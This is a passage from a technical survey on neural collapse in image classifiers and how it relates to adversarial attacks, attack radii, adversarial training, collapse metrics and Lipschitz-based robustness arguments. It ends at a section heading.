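# Neural collapse in adversarially trained networks and the effect of the attack radius

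## What neural collapse is, what an attack radius is, and how collapse is measured

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in image classifiers late in training. These classifiers turn each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and then apply a linear rule to them. If training continues after the classifier labels all its training images correctly, the features of images in the same class draw together until they nearly coincide, and the points where they gather, one per class, end up equally far from one another. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, after training three families of network on seven standard image collections. They also reported that the networks became harder to fool during the same stretch of training.

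An adversarial attack is a small change to an image, computed from the network itself, that makes the network misclassify it. The attack radius is the limit on how large the change may be. Even when the radius is too small for a person to notice the change, an attack can take an ordinarily trained network from nearly perfect accuracy to misclassifying almost every image. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Attacks and changes of training method both move features, which raises the questions of what happens to the equally spaced points in each case and whether their arrangement is related to how well a network resists attack. Most of the vocabulary for these questions comes from a handful of papers, which sometimes use the same name for different quantities.

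### Features, class means and the end of training

The features $h(x)$ of an image $x$ are the input to the network's final layer. In ResNet18, a common mid-sized network, $h(x)$ is a vector of 512 numbers. For each class $c$, the final layer has a weight vector $w_c$ and a scalar bias $b_c$. It gives the class the score $\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The final layer can only divide feature space with flat boundaries, so to classify accurately, $h$ must map images to features that such boundaries can separate by class.

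Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. This loss never quite reaches zero. An image whose right class gets a probability of 90% is already classified correctly but has a loss of 0.105, which falls to 0.001 at 99.9%. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss after the network classifies every training image correctly, and Papyan and colleagues call this stage the terminal phase of training. They dated its start from 99.9% accuracy on the training images (99.6% for ImageNet, the largest dataset), because mislabelled images in several of the datasets can keep a network from reaching 100%. They trained for 350 epochs, or passes through the training set, and for 300 on ImageNet.

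Suppose there are $C$ classes with equally many training images in each. Let $\mu_c$ be the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ the average over all images. The useful quantity is the difference

$$m_c = \mu_c - \mu_G,$$

and "class mean" will refer to this centred vector unless the text says otherwise. Two covariance matrices then describe the layout of the features:

$$\Sigma_B = \operatorname{Ave}_c\, m_c m_c^\top, \qquad \Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top .$$

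The between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ measures how far apart the class means are and in which directions. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ measures how widely the features of a class's images scatter around their mean. The two covariances add up to the total covariance of the features. In statistical terms, the class means are signal and the scatter is noise. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2021) use these terms in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, which shows that networks trained on squared error also collapse.

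Neural collapse consists of four tendencies as training proceeds:

- NC1: the scatter within classes vanishes, $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
- NC2: the class means approach equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$.
- NC3: each weight vector $w_c$ lines up with its class mean $m_c$, up to a scale factor common to all classes.
- NC4: the network's answer for an image becomes the class whose mean lies nearest to the image's features.

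### The simplex

The arrangement in NC2 has the full name simplex equiangular tight frame, usually cut to simplex. With three classes it is three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart. One can build it from the coordinate axes. Take (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and subtract their average, which turns the first into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Then stretch by $\sqrt{3/2}$ to get (0.816, −0.408, −0.408). The result has length 1, and its inner product with either of its neighbours is −1/2, the cosine of 120 degrees. For $C$ classes the same recipe gives the columns of

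$$\sqrt{\tfrac{C}{C-1}}\left(I - \tfrac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. Any rotated, reflected or rescaled copy also counts as a simplex. With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10 (a collection of small colour photographs and the workhorse of this literature), the cosine is −1/9 and the angle about 96.4 degrees. With a hundred classes the angle is 90.6 degrees. A simplex with many vertices is therefore hard to tell from a set of perpendicular vectors.

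The value $-1/(C-1)$ is the smallest cosine that $C$ equiangular vectors can have, so it corresponds to the widest possible angle between them. Let $u_1,\dots,u_C$ be vectors of length 1 whose pairwise cosines all equal $s$. The squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)s$, which cannot be negative, so $s$ cannot fall below $-1/(C-1)$. Class means sum to zero because the global average has been subtracted from them. If they also have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, the squared length of the sum is exactly zero and $s$ must equal $-1/(C-1)$. The empirical content of NC2 is therefore that the lengths and angles become equal, since centring then determines the angle.

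NC3 and NC4 also come partly free. Papyan and colleagues start from an older result of Webb and Lowe, who worked out the best final layer for fixed features under squared error: $W = \frac{1}{C}M^\top \Sigma_T^\dagger$, where $M$ has the class means as its columns, $\Sigma_T$ is the total covariance and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse (an inverse restricted to the directions in which a matrix is not zero). If the scatter within classes has vanished, $\Sigma_T$ equals $\Sigma_B = \frac{1}{C}MM^\top$, and the formula reduces to $W = M^\dagger$. For a simplex, $M^\dagger$ is just a multiple of $M^\top$. Every weight vector is then a multiple of its class mean, which is NC3. For NC4, expand the squared distance from an image to a class mean:

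$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2 - 2\langle h-\mu_G,\, m_c\rangle + \lVert m_c\rVert^2 .$$

The term $\lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, and so is $\lVert m_c\rVert^2$ once the means have equal length. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest inner product, and a final layer made of class means will choose that class. Papyan and colleagues prove a matching statement for the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards when the features are fixed and separable. So NC1 and NC2 are the most surprising of the properties, at least where the final layer is close to optimal for the features it receives.

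### What a radius measures

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, and each number is a brightness level from 0 to 255. An attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to these numbers, and the radius $\epsilon$ caps the size of $\delta$ in some norm, here either $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$ is its largest absolute entry, so an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 lets every colour value of every pixel move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The radius is divided by 255 because brightness is usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but some papers keep the raw scale and write the same radius as 8. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.

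Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), whose experiments in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* supply much of the evidence on this topic, use radii of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 128/255 for $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10. The $\ell_2$ radius allows a smaller change in Euclidean terms, even though the number is sixteen times larger, because an $\ell_\infty$ attack that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8 levels has a Euclidean length of about 443/255. An $\ell_2$ attack of radius 128/255 can shift one colour value by half the brightness range, or every value by a little over 2 levels. The same $\ell_2$ radius allows a smaller change per value in a larger image when the change is spread evenly. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with pictures 160 pixels across, Su and colleagues raise the radius to 1536/255, which allows an even change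 of between 5 and 6 levels per value.

The radius sets what an attacker may do, and some algorithm still has to find a damaging perturbation inside it. The simplest takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would hurt the network more, and moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

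$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ the true label, $\alpha$ the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the projection that returns the image to within the radius. Each round computes the gradient at the current image and moves each colour value by $\alpha$, usually 2 levels, in the direction of the gradient's sign. The projection then brings any value more than 8 levels from the original back to that limit. A value that starts at 100 and always gets a positive sign becomes 102, 104, 106 and 108 after four rounds; the fifth takes it to 110 and the projection returns it to 108. If the sign flips in the next round, the value drops to 106. The attack takes repeated steps because the gradient changes as the image moves, so a direction that raised the loss at the start may not raise it four steps later.

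Su and colleagues run ten such rounds on CIFAR-10, starting from the original image. The ordinary, untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label. They also use a targeted version, which picks a wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label. The distinction matters for geometry because an untargeted attack doesn't specify which wrong class each image should end up in.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

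Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. With $\theta$ for the parameters of the network, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the radius that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which finds parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, PGD attacks the current network on each batch of training images, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the attacked images alone. A variant called TRADES instead fits the clean images and penalises any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions.

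This alternation might not work, since parameters that make one perturbation harmless could make the network vulnerable to another. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem addresses this concern by showing that the gradient taken at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because networks are not smooth in the required sense and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images falls steadily through training.

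Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, and it means little unless the attack, norm and radius are stated. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8, and it scored 87.3% on clean test images. At the same radius, its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against 7 rounds of PGD and 45.8% against 20 rounds. It scored 86.0% against perturbations computed on a different, ordinarily trained copy of the network. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the best attack within the same radius, so a weak attack can overstate its robustness.

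The training radius limits the attacks used in training, and the evaluation radius limits those used in testing. Mądry and colleagues kept the trained networks fixed and varied the evaluation radius. Accuracy at radii below the training radius was at least as high as at the training radius. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it dropped sharply soon after the evaluation radius passed the training radius of 0.3 (about 76 brightness levels). Measures of collapse also depend on both radii. Attacking a fixed network at several radii shows how its features change with the evaluation radius, while training several networks at different radii and attacking them all alike shows the effect of the training radius.

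### Formulas for the amount of collapse

No trained network collapses completely, so studies track numbers that would be zero under perfect collapse. Lower values of all the measures in the following table mean more collapse. Hats mark vectors scaled to length 1, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| What it measures | Papyan and colleagues | Su and colleagues | Effect of doubling all features |
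|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter within classes (NC1) | $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)/C$ | $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_B^\dagger\Sigma_W)$ | none |
| Unequal lengths (NC2) | $\operatorname{std}_c\lVert m_c\rVert \,/\, \operatorname{avg}_c\lVert m_c\rVert$ | $\operatorname{std}_c\lVert m_c\rVert$ | none on the left; doubles on the right |
| Unequal angles (NC2) | $\operatorname{avg}_{c\ne c'}\left\lvert\langle\hat m_c,\hat m_{c'}\rangle+\frac{1}{C-1}\right\rvert$ | same | none |
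| Weights out of line (NC3) | $\left\lVert \frac{W^\top}{\lVert W\rVert_F}-\frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert_F}\right\rVert_F^2$ | $\sqrt{\sum_c\lVert\hat w_c-\hat m_c\rVert^2}$ | none |
| Nearest-mean mismatch (NC4) | share of images where network and nearest mean disagree | same | none, if the weights halve to match |

The trace in the NC1 row divides noise by signal in each direction. It uses a pseudo-inverse because $C$ class means span at most $C-1$ directions, nine out of 512 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, so $\Sigma_B$ has no ordinary inverse. Scatter in the other 503 directions therefore adds nothing to the trace. Such scatter could persist while the NC1 curve went to zero, so the curve is evidence for something a little weaker than the usual definition of NC1, which requires all of $\Sigma_W$ to vanish. Leaving this scatter out is probably right for a classifier whose weights lie along the class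 means, since scatter perpendicular to the weights cannot change a score.

The two versions of the trace differ by a factor of $C$, the number of classes, so a value of 0.5 in one paper corresponds to 0.05 in the other with ten classes and 0.005 with a hundred.

The choice of variability index changes the values further. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026) divides total scatter by total separation, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W)/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_B)$. This ratio needs no pseudo-inverse and takes so little computation that it can be calculated for every layer after every epoch. It counts scatter in all 512 feature directions. In an idealised case, ten class means form a perfect simplex, each mean has length 10, and the scatter has variance 1 in every direction. For these same features, the trace used by Su and colleagues is 0.81, the one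 used by Papyan and colleagues is 0.081, and the ratio used by Sciandra and colleagues is 5.12. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (Xu and Liu, 2023) proposes another index, tied to the loss of a linear classifier fitted to the features.

The standard deviation of the class means' lengths depends on scale, so it must be divided by the average length to measure how unequal they are. If three class means have lengths 9, 10 and 11, the standard deviation is 0.82, and dividing by the average of 10 gives 0.082. If all three lengths halve to 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the relative spread is still 0.082 because the arrangement has the same shape. The raw standard deviation falls to 0.41, and a reader who saw only that value fall would wrongly conclude that the lengths had become more equal.

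Scale can change like this for reasons unrelated to shape. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Collapse by Design* that enlarging the features and shrinking the final weights to match leaves every score unchanged, so cross-entropy alone does not fix the size of the features. The training radius can also affect scale. Cao, Chen and Liu (2025) report in *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks* that the simplex shrinks under adversarial training, and shrinks more at larger radii. A raw spread that falls as the radius grows is therefore weak evidence of better-matched lengths. It is also uncertain which version of the spread Su and colleagues used for their published curves. They print the raw formula but add that they computed their statistics with code released by Han and colleagues, who describe their own plots as analogous to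 the ones with relative spread.

The angles between class means do not depend on the means' lengths. If three class means in a plane stand 110, 120 and 130 degrees apart, the cosines are −0.34, −0.50 and −0.64, and their average distance from −1/2 is 0.10, so a value of 0.10 with three classes corresponds to errors of up to 10 degrees.

The two measures of alignment between weights and class means both remove scale but give different values. If every weight vector in a ten-class network makes an angle of 10 degrees with its class mean, and all lengths are equal, the squared whole-matrix distance of Papyan and colleagues is 0.03. The class-by-class distance of Su and colleagues, which sums over classes and then takes a square root, is 0.55. The whole-matrix distance also rises when some classes have longer means than others and the lengths of the weight vectors do not vary in the same proportion.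 The class-by-class distance, which Su and colleagues take from Han and colleagues, depends only on direction.

Comparing two sets of class means, say those of clean and of attacked images, calls for one more formula. Su and colleagues take the average angle between corresponding class means,

$$\operatorname{avg}_c \arccos\langle \hat m_c, \hat m'_c\rangle ,$$

and call it simplex similarity, which is an unfortunate name for a quantity that is zero when the two simplices point the same way. For ten classes, 96.4 degrees (1.68 radians) is what one would find if every class mean had moved to the position of another class. The formula contains no lengths, so a simplex and a copy of half its size are at angle zero. They also report a version without centring, $\arccos$ of the cosine between $\mu_c$ and $\mu'_c$, and this one needs a different yardstick. When the global mean is long compared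 with the class means, all the uncentred vectors point roughly the same way. If it is three times as long and perpendicular to them, a complete swap of classes registers as about 27 degrees.

Papers do not all use the labels NC1 to NC4 in the same way. Koromilas and colleagues use NC4 for the biases of the final layer becoming equal, and test for collapse with quantities such as the effective rank of the within-class scatter, which is roughly the number of directions in which it extends. They conclude from these measures that ordinary cross-entropy training fails to reach neural collapse on CIFAR-10, where Papyan and colleagues had found it pervasive. The conflict is partly real, because no finite training run reaches exact collapse, but it also comes partly from the choice of measure. Effective rank does not change when all the scatter shrinks by the same factor, so a cluster ten times tighter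 gets the same score.

### What has to accompany the number

Even with the formula settled, the same network can give very different values depending on which features go into it.

Collapse differs most clearly between training and test images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran show that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapses on the training set but not on the test set. Han and colleagues found some collapse on test images in several combinations of dataset and network, but it developed much more slowly, its measures ended at higher values, and it tended to be weaker on harder datasets. Part of the difference comes from how collapse is measured, because a misclassified test image usually lies nearer to another class's mean but counts as scatter around its own.

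Collapse measured on attacked images depends on the attack's norm, radius and number of rounds, and also on the network under attack. Su and colleagues recompute the perturbations for the network at each epoch they measure. Perturbations from an earlier epoch would be weaker because they were computed for a different version of the network. Similarly, perturbations computed for another network had little effect in the CIFAR-10 test of Mądry and colleagues.

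Once an attack succeeds, an image has two labels, the true one and the one the network now predicts, and either can define the classes. Suppose an untargeted attack sends half of the cats exactly onto the dog mean and half onto the deer mean. If images are grouped by true label, the cat mean lies midway between those two means, at two thirds of the usual distance from the centre, with no image near it and a large scatter. The same images form perfectly tight clusters when grouped by predicted label. However, the predicted groups are unequal in size and some may be empty, while the definitions of NC1 to NC4 assume balanced classes.

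The choice of class means can matter just as much. Suppose a targeted attack moves every image of each class exactly onto the mean of the next class in the list. If the class means are computed from the attacked images, grouped by true label, the scatter is zero and the simplex is perfect, even though the network misclassifies every image. If they are computed from the clean training images, the nearest mean is always the wrong one. Su and colleagues use the images' own means for NC1 to NC4. They use the clean training means to compute the accuracy of a nearest-mean classifier and the rate at which it agrees with the network. Higher values are better for both of these, unlike for the measures in the table. Papyan and colleagues measure mismatch on test images against training means, so their NC4 curve is closer to one minus this agreement rate than to the NC4 of Su and colleagues.

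The last choice is which layer to measure. The definitions use the features just before the final layer, but researchers often apply the same formulas to earlier layers, where the features are stacks of two-dimensional maps. After its first group of blocks, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 has 64 maps of 32 by 32 values, or 65,536 numbers per image, and the covariance matrix of these features has more than four billion entries. Su and colleagues shrink the features by averaging over neighbouring positions before they take the pseudo-inverse. Sciandra and colleagues instead flatten the maps into one vector and use their ratio, which takes less computation. The two papers' values for inner layers therefore differ in both inputs and formulas.

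## The first claim that collapse brings robustness: Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named neural collapse and were the first to argue that it protects a network from attack. They supported this claim with one experiment and a short argument from linear algebra, both of which concern standard training, where no attacked images are used.

### The DeepFool measurements

Papyan and colleagues measured robustness for all 21 pairings of their three network families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) with their seven datasets. For each network they drew 100 test images and attacked them at successive stages of training with DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that flips the network's answer. DeepFool has no fixed radius. It returns a perturbation $\delta(x)$ for every image, and the robustness score is the average of

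$$\frac{\lVert \delta(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2},$$

the length of the perturbation as a fraction of the length of the image.

Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, the score rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 across the networks. For the median network, the required perturbation grew by about 2.5% of the image's length. Most of the improvement in robustness during training came in this terminal phase.

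The mean is almost ten times the median, so the gains were very uneven. Twenty-one gains with a mean of 0.2452 add up to 5.15. The eleven smallest contribute at most 0.28, because none exceeds the median, so the ten largest must average at least 0.49, about half the length of an image. Gains that large probably came from the easiest datasets. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which introduced the attack, reported scores of 0.11 and 0.20 for two MNIST networks, 0.023 and 0.030 for two CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.0019 and 0.0027 for two ImageNet networks. The median gain of 0.0252 would double the lower CIFAR-10 score and multiply the lower ImageNet score by 14, but add only about an eighth to the higher MNIST score. A proportional gain for each network would have been more informative than the mean or the median.

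It is also unclear whether collapse contributed to the gain. On six of the seven datasets the learning rate dropped tenfold a third of the way through training and again at two thirds, and weight decay pulled the weights towards zero throughout. Either could move the decision boundary. Papyan and colleagues had no comparison network that trained for as long without collapsing, so their evidence shows only that collapse and the gain in robustness happened over the same epochs. They also measured collapse on training images and robustness on test images.

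The score differs from robust accuracy in two ways. It counts any change of the predicted label, even if the original prediction was wrong, and on ImageNet the finished networks misclassified more than a third of the test images. It is also an average distance, which can rise while robust accuracy at a given radius stays the same. Suppose half the images change label at a relative distance of 0.01 and half at 0.03, and further training moves the second half to 0.08. The average rises from 0.02 to 0.045, a gain close to the published median, but the share of images that keep their label under an attack of relative size 0.02 stays at 50%.

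### What DeepFool can and cannot establish

For a linear classifier with two classes and score $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$, the boundary is flat and lies at distance $|f(x)|/\lVert w\rVert$ from the image $x$. DeepFool treats a neural network as linear around the current image. For each wrong class, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the predicted class's lead in score by the length of that lead's gradient with respect to the image. It moves the image straight to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats until the label changes, usually within three rounds. If "cat" leads "dog" by 6 with a gradient of length 20, and leads "deer" by 4 with a gradient of length 8, the estimated distances are 0.3 and 0.5. DeepFool therefore moves the image toward the boundary with "dog", although "deer" has the second-highest score.

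When DeepFool succeeds, the perturbation flips the label, so its length is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the method is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though they believed it came close. Later work found that its perturbations were much longer than necessary. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) added a step that turns the perturbation towards the shortest path to the boundary. The table gives the median perturbation lengths for both attacks.

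| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.26 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, standard training | 0.31 | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 1.36 | 0.80 | 1.7 |

The shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. DeepFool's perturbations came fairly close to that on a small network, where their cosine with the perpendicular direction was 0.89. On a ResNet18 the cosine was 0.14, so they ran almost parallel to the boundary.

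A constant excess would cancel out in a comparison between epochs, but the excess varies from network to network, so it may also vary as one network trains. If the boundary stayed 0.09 away while the ratio went from 1.7 to 2.9, DeepFool's estimate would rise from 0.15 to 0.26. There is no evidence that this happened in the 2020 experiment, but DeepFool alone cannot rule it out. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had themselves warned that a crude attack can mislead in this way. When they fine-tuned a network on attacked images, the effect on robustness looked larger under a one-step attack than under DeepFool. Repeating the 2020 measurements with a stronger attack would remove much of the doubt, but not all of it, because none of the 102 attack implementations compared in *AttackBench* (2024) reached a perfect score for finding the smallest perturbation.

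### From equal spacing to a guaranteed radius

Papyan and colleagues explain the gain through singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. When the nonzero singular values of a matrix differ greatly, solving equations with it can turn small noise into large errors. When the class means form a simplex, their matrix has $C-1$ nonzero singular values, all equal, so it avoids this problem. They also prove that a simplex is the best arrangement for class means of bounded length when a little Gaussian noise disturbs the features. Both arguments assume noise in the features, whereas an attacker changes pixels.

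Getting from features to pixels takes one more quantity. Let every class mean have length $r$. In a simplex the cosine between any two of them is $-1/(C-1)$, so

$$\lVert m_c - m_{c'}\rVert^2 = 2r^2 + \frac{2r^2}{C-1} = \frac{2C}{C-1}\,r^2 .$$

Neighbouring means are therefore $r\sqrt{2C/(C-1)}$ apart. Under NC4 the network picks the nearest mean, so the boundary between two classes runs halfway between their means, and a feature exactly at its class mean is

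$$r\sqrt{\frac{C}{2(C-1)}}$$

from the boundary. This comes to $0.866r$ for three classes, $0.745r$ for ten and $0.711r$ for a hundred.

Now suppose that the feature map $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that $\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \le L\lVert x-x'\rVert$ for every pair of inputs. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can then move the features by at most $L\epsilon$. If the features of an image start at distance $s$ from their class mean, no perturbation shorter than

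$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{L}\left(r\sqrt{\frac{C}{2(C-1)}} - s\right)$$

can change the answer. Each part of neural collapse has a role in this formula. NC1 brings $s$ to zero on the training images, NC2 makes the smallest distance between means as large as it can be for a given $r$, and NC3 and NC4 put the boundary halfway. With ten classes, $r = 10$ and $s = 0$, a guarantee at the $\ell_2$ radius of 128/255 requires $L$ to be below about 15. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 8/255, which can be 443/255 long in Euclidean terms, the limit on $L$ is about 4.3.

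The same reasoning underlies a whole class of defences with guarantees. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) state that, under the $\ell_2$ norm, the guaranteed radius is the lead of the top score over the next, divided by $\sqrt2$ times the Lipschitz constant of the score function. For a collapsed network with weights $w_c = \alpha m_c$, the lead is $\alpha r^2 C/(C-1)$ and the final layer stretches features by at most $\alpha r\sqrt{C/(C-1)}$. Using $L$ times that stretch as the Lipschitz constant gives exactly the radius derived above for $s=0$. Because its singular values are equal, the final layer stretches all directions among the class means equally, so using its maximum stretch in the formula does not weaken the guarantee.

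### Why collapse does not fix the radius

The formula depends on the ratio $r/L$, and neural collapse does not constrain $L$. The size of $r$ alone is uninformative, since doubling every feature doubles both $r$ and $L$. NC1 to NC4 are conditions on a finite set of training images, so they do not constrain the feature map between those images. A map could send every image within a distance of 0.001 of a training image to the right class mean, and all other images to the mean of some wrong class. It would satisfy all four conditions but fail against any perturbation slightly longer than 0.001.

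The training data impose a minimum on $L$. If two images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart and their features sit on two of ten class means, $L$ must be at least $1.49r/D$, so the guaranteed radius cannot exceed $D/2$. The data impose no corresponding maximum. Brau and colleagues note that a standard feed-forward network always has a finite Lipschitz constant, but that its value after ordinary training is unknown. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an estimate that takes little compute, but it is usually far too high, which makes the guaranteed radius too small to be useful.

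Measurements suggest that the Lipschitz constant keeps changing while the class means settle. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports upper and lower bounds on the constant for fully connected networks trained on a small one-dimensional version of MNIST. Both bounds rose during training and levelled off only late. Cross-entropy training also tends to widen the gaps between scores, so the gaps and the constant can grow together, and collapse alone does not determine which grows faster.

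This is also why orthogonal weights are a stronger condition than a simplex in the last layer. Papyan and colleagues cite earlier defences that push a network's weight matrices towards orthogonality. Orthogonality in every layer limits how much a perturbation can grow anywhere between the pixels and the scores. The simplex gives what they call "an *implicit* form of stability in the last-layer", and the earlier layers may amplify a perturbation by any amount before it reaches that layer.

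The other gap in the argument is that $s$ need not be small for images outside the training set, such as test images or attacked images. In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an interview about their later work, Han, Papyan and Donoho described predicting robustness from collapse on test data as future work. Su and colleagues point out that the 2020 claim seems to conflict with the well-known fragility of standard networks, and found that small PGD attacks destroy the simplex even on training images. The conflict is mild if the claim is read as a comparison between epochs, since a network can become several times harder to fool and still fail at the usual radii. Some later defences build on the margin argument by fixing the class means as a simplex before training, but this too leaves $L$ free unless they add another constraint.

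### Compression as a cause of fragility

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) appear to take the opposite position in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*. They compare a network with a classifier that picks the class of the nearest training point, which they treat as optimal. They show that the network may tolerate perturbations only $1/\sqrt d$ as long as those the classifier tolerates, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$, the tolerated perturbations would be about 55 times shorter.

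In the simplest version of their theorem, each of $d$ classes has one training point, a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. These points are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so the nearest-point classifier stays correct under any perturbation shorter than about $\sqrt{d/2}$. The proof then uses a linear network that outputs 1 for the right class and 0 for all others. The score for one class must be zero at the other $d-1$ points, so its gradient must be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves a single direction. The class's own training point has length about $\sqrt d$, but its component in that direction is typically about 1. An attacker needs to change little more than this component, so a perturbation of constant length is enough however large $d$ becomes. In Gao and colleagues' terms, the network has compressed $d$ useful features into one.

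This network has also undergone perfect neural collapse, as measured at its outputs. Each class occupies one point, and the output vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on form a simplex once their average is subtracted. Another function can take the same values at the same training points and be far more robust. The outputs are $\sqrt2$ apart and the inputs about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so by Kirszbraun's theorem some function through these values has a Lipschitz constant of about $1/\sqrt d$ everywhere. The margin formula then gives it a radius of $\sqrt{d/2}$, as large as the nearest-point classifier's. The two functions have identical collapse on the training data but differ in robustness by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, entirely because their values of $L$ differ. The theorem of Gao and colleagues is therefore compatible with the margin argument and is an example of the case that argument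 leaves open.

"Compression" also has different meanings. NC1 concerns the scatter of features, whereas Gao and colleagues define compression as the cosine between the input gradient of a score difference and the direction from an image to the nearest image of another class. When this cosine is small, the network makes little use of what separates the two images, and an attacker can get the same change in score with a much shorter step along the gradient than toward the other image.

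Their proofs extend to deeper linear networks and to two classes with $2^d$ points in total. For nonlinear networks they prove a local result, but its factor of $\sqrt d$ depends on treating the gradients and the direction between classes as independent random vectors. The tests on real images are small. For MNIST they took five pictures of a 7, blanked out part of the stroke until the network classified each as a 1, and used half the distance between the original and altered pictures as the perturbation needed to change a person's answer. The attacks needed between 25% and 82% of that distance. For ImageNet they took four photographs of English springers and found the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound for each. The attacks needed 6% to 8% of half the distance between the two. The ImageNet comparison makes the supposedly optimal classifier look better than it is, because pixel distance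 is a poor way to tell dog breeds apart.

Gao and colleagues also show that the cosine predicts the length of the successful perturbation, very well in small linear networks and roughly in the image networks once they allow for changes in the gradient. However, for a linear score with its boundary halfway between the two images, the cosine equals the ratio of the two distances by trigonometry. Agreement between the cosine and the ratio is therefore a good check on the geometry but weak evidence for a "root cause", because it doesn't explain why training produces small cosines. *Feature Averaging* (2024) partly explains this in a simplified setting. It proves that gradient descent gives each hidden neuron a weighted average of several useful features, and argues that this averaging makes networks easier to attack.

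*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) uses "compressibility" in yet another sense, as a property of weight matrices. A layer is compressible if a few neurons or a few singular values dominate it, so that deleting the rest would change it little. The paper's bounds link this property directly to $L$. For example, if a layer has 100 singular values of 1, their squares add up to 100. If four equal singular values carry the same total, each must be 5, and the layer can amplify a well-aimed perturbation five times as much.

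Their experiments are the strongest evidence on either side that some kind of compression matters, because they deliberately varied compressibility. They trained networks with increasing pressure towards compressible weights and attacked them with AutoPGD, a stronger variant of PGD. In some experiments they held the overall size of the weights fixed. Robust accuracy fell as compressibility rose in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. The effect persisted under adversarial training at the usual radii, and when they froze a network trained on CIFAR-100 and fitted only a new final layer for CIFAR-10.

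Barsbey and colleagues did not track class means or within-class scatter, so their results do not show that more collapsed networks are more fragile. At the final layer, collapse even works against compressibility, because a collapsed layer for ten classes has nine equal singular values and one zero, which is almost as even a spread as its size allows. Harmful compressibility would have to arise in earlier layers, whose weights NC1 to NC4 do not constrain.

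## Ordinarily trained networks under attack: points move to the wrong class mean

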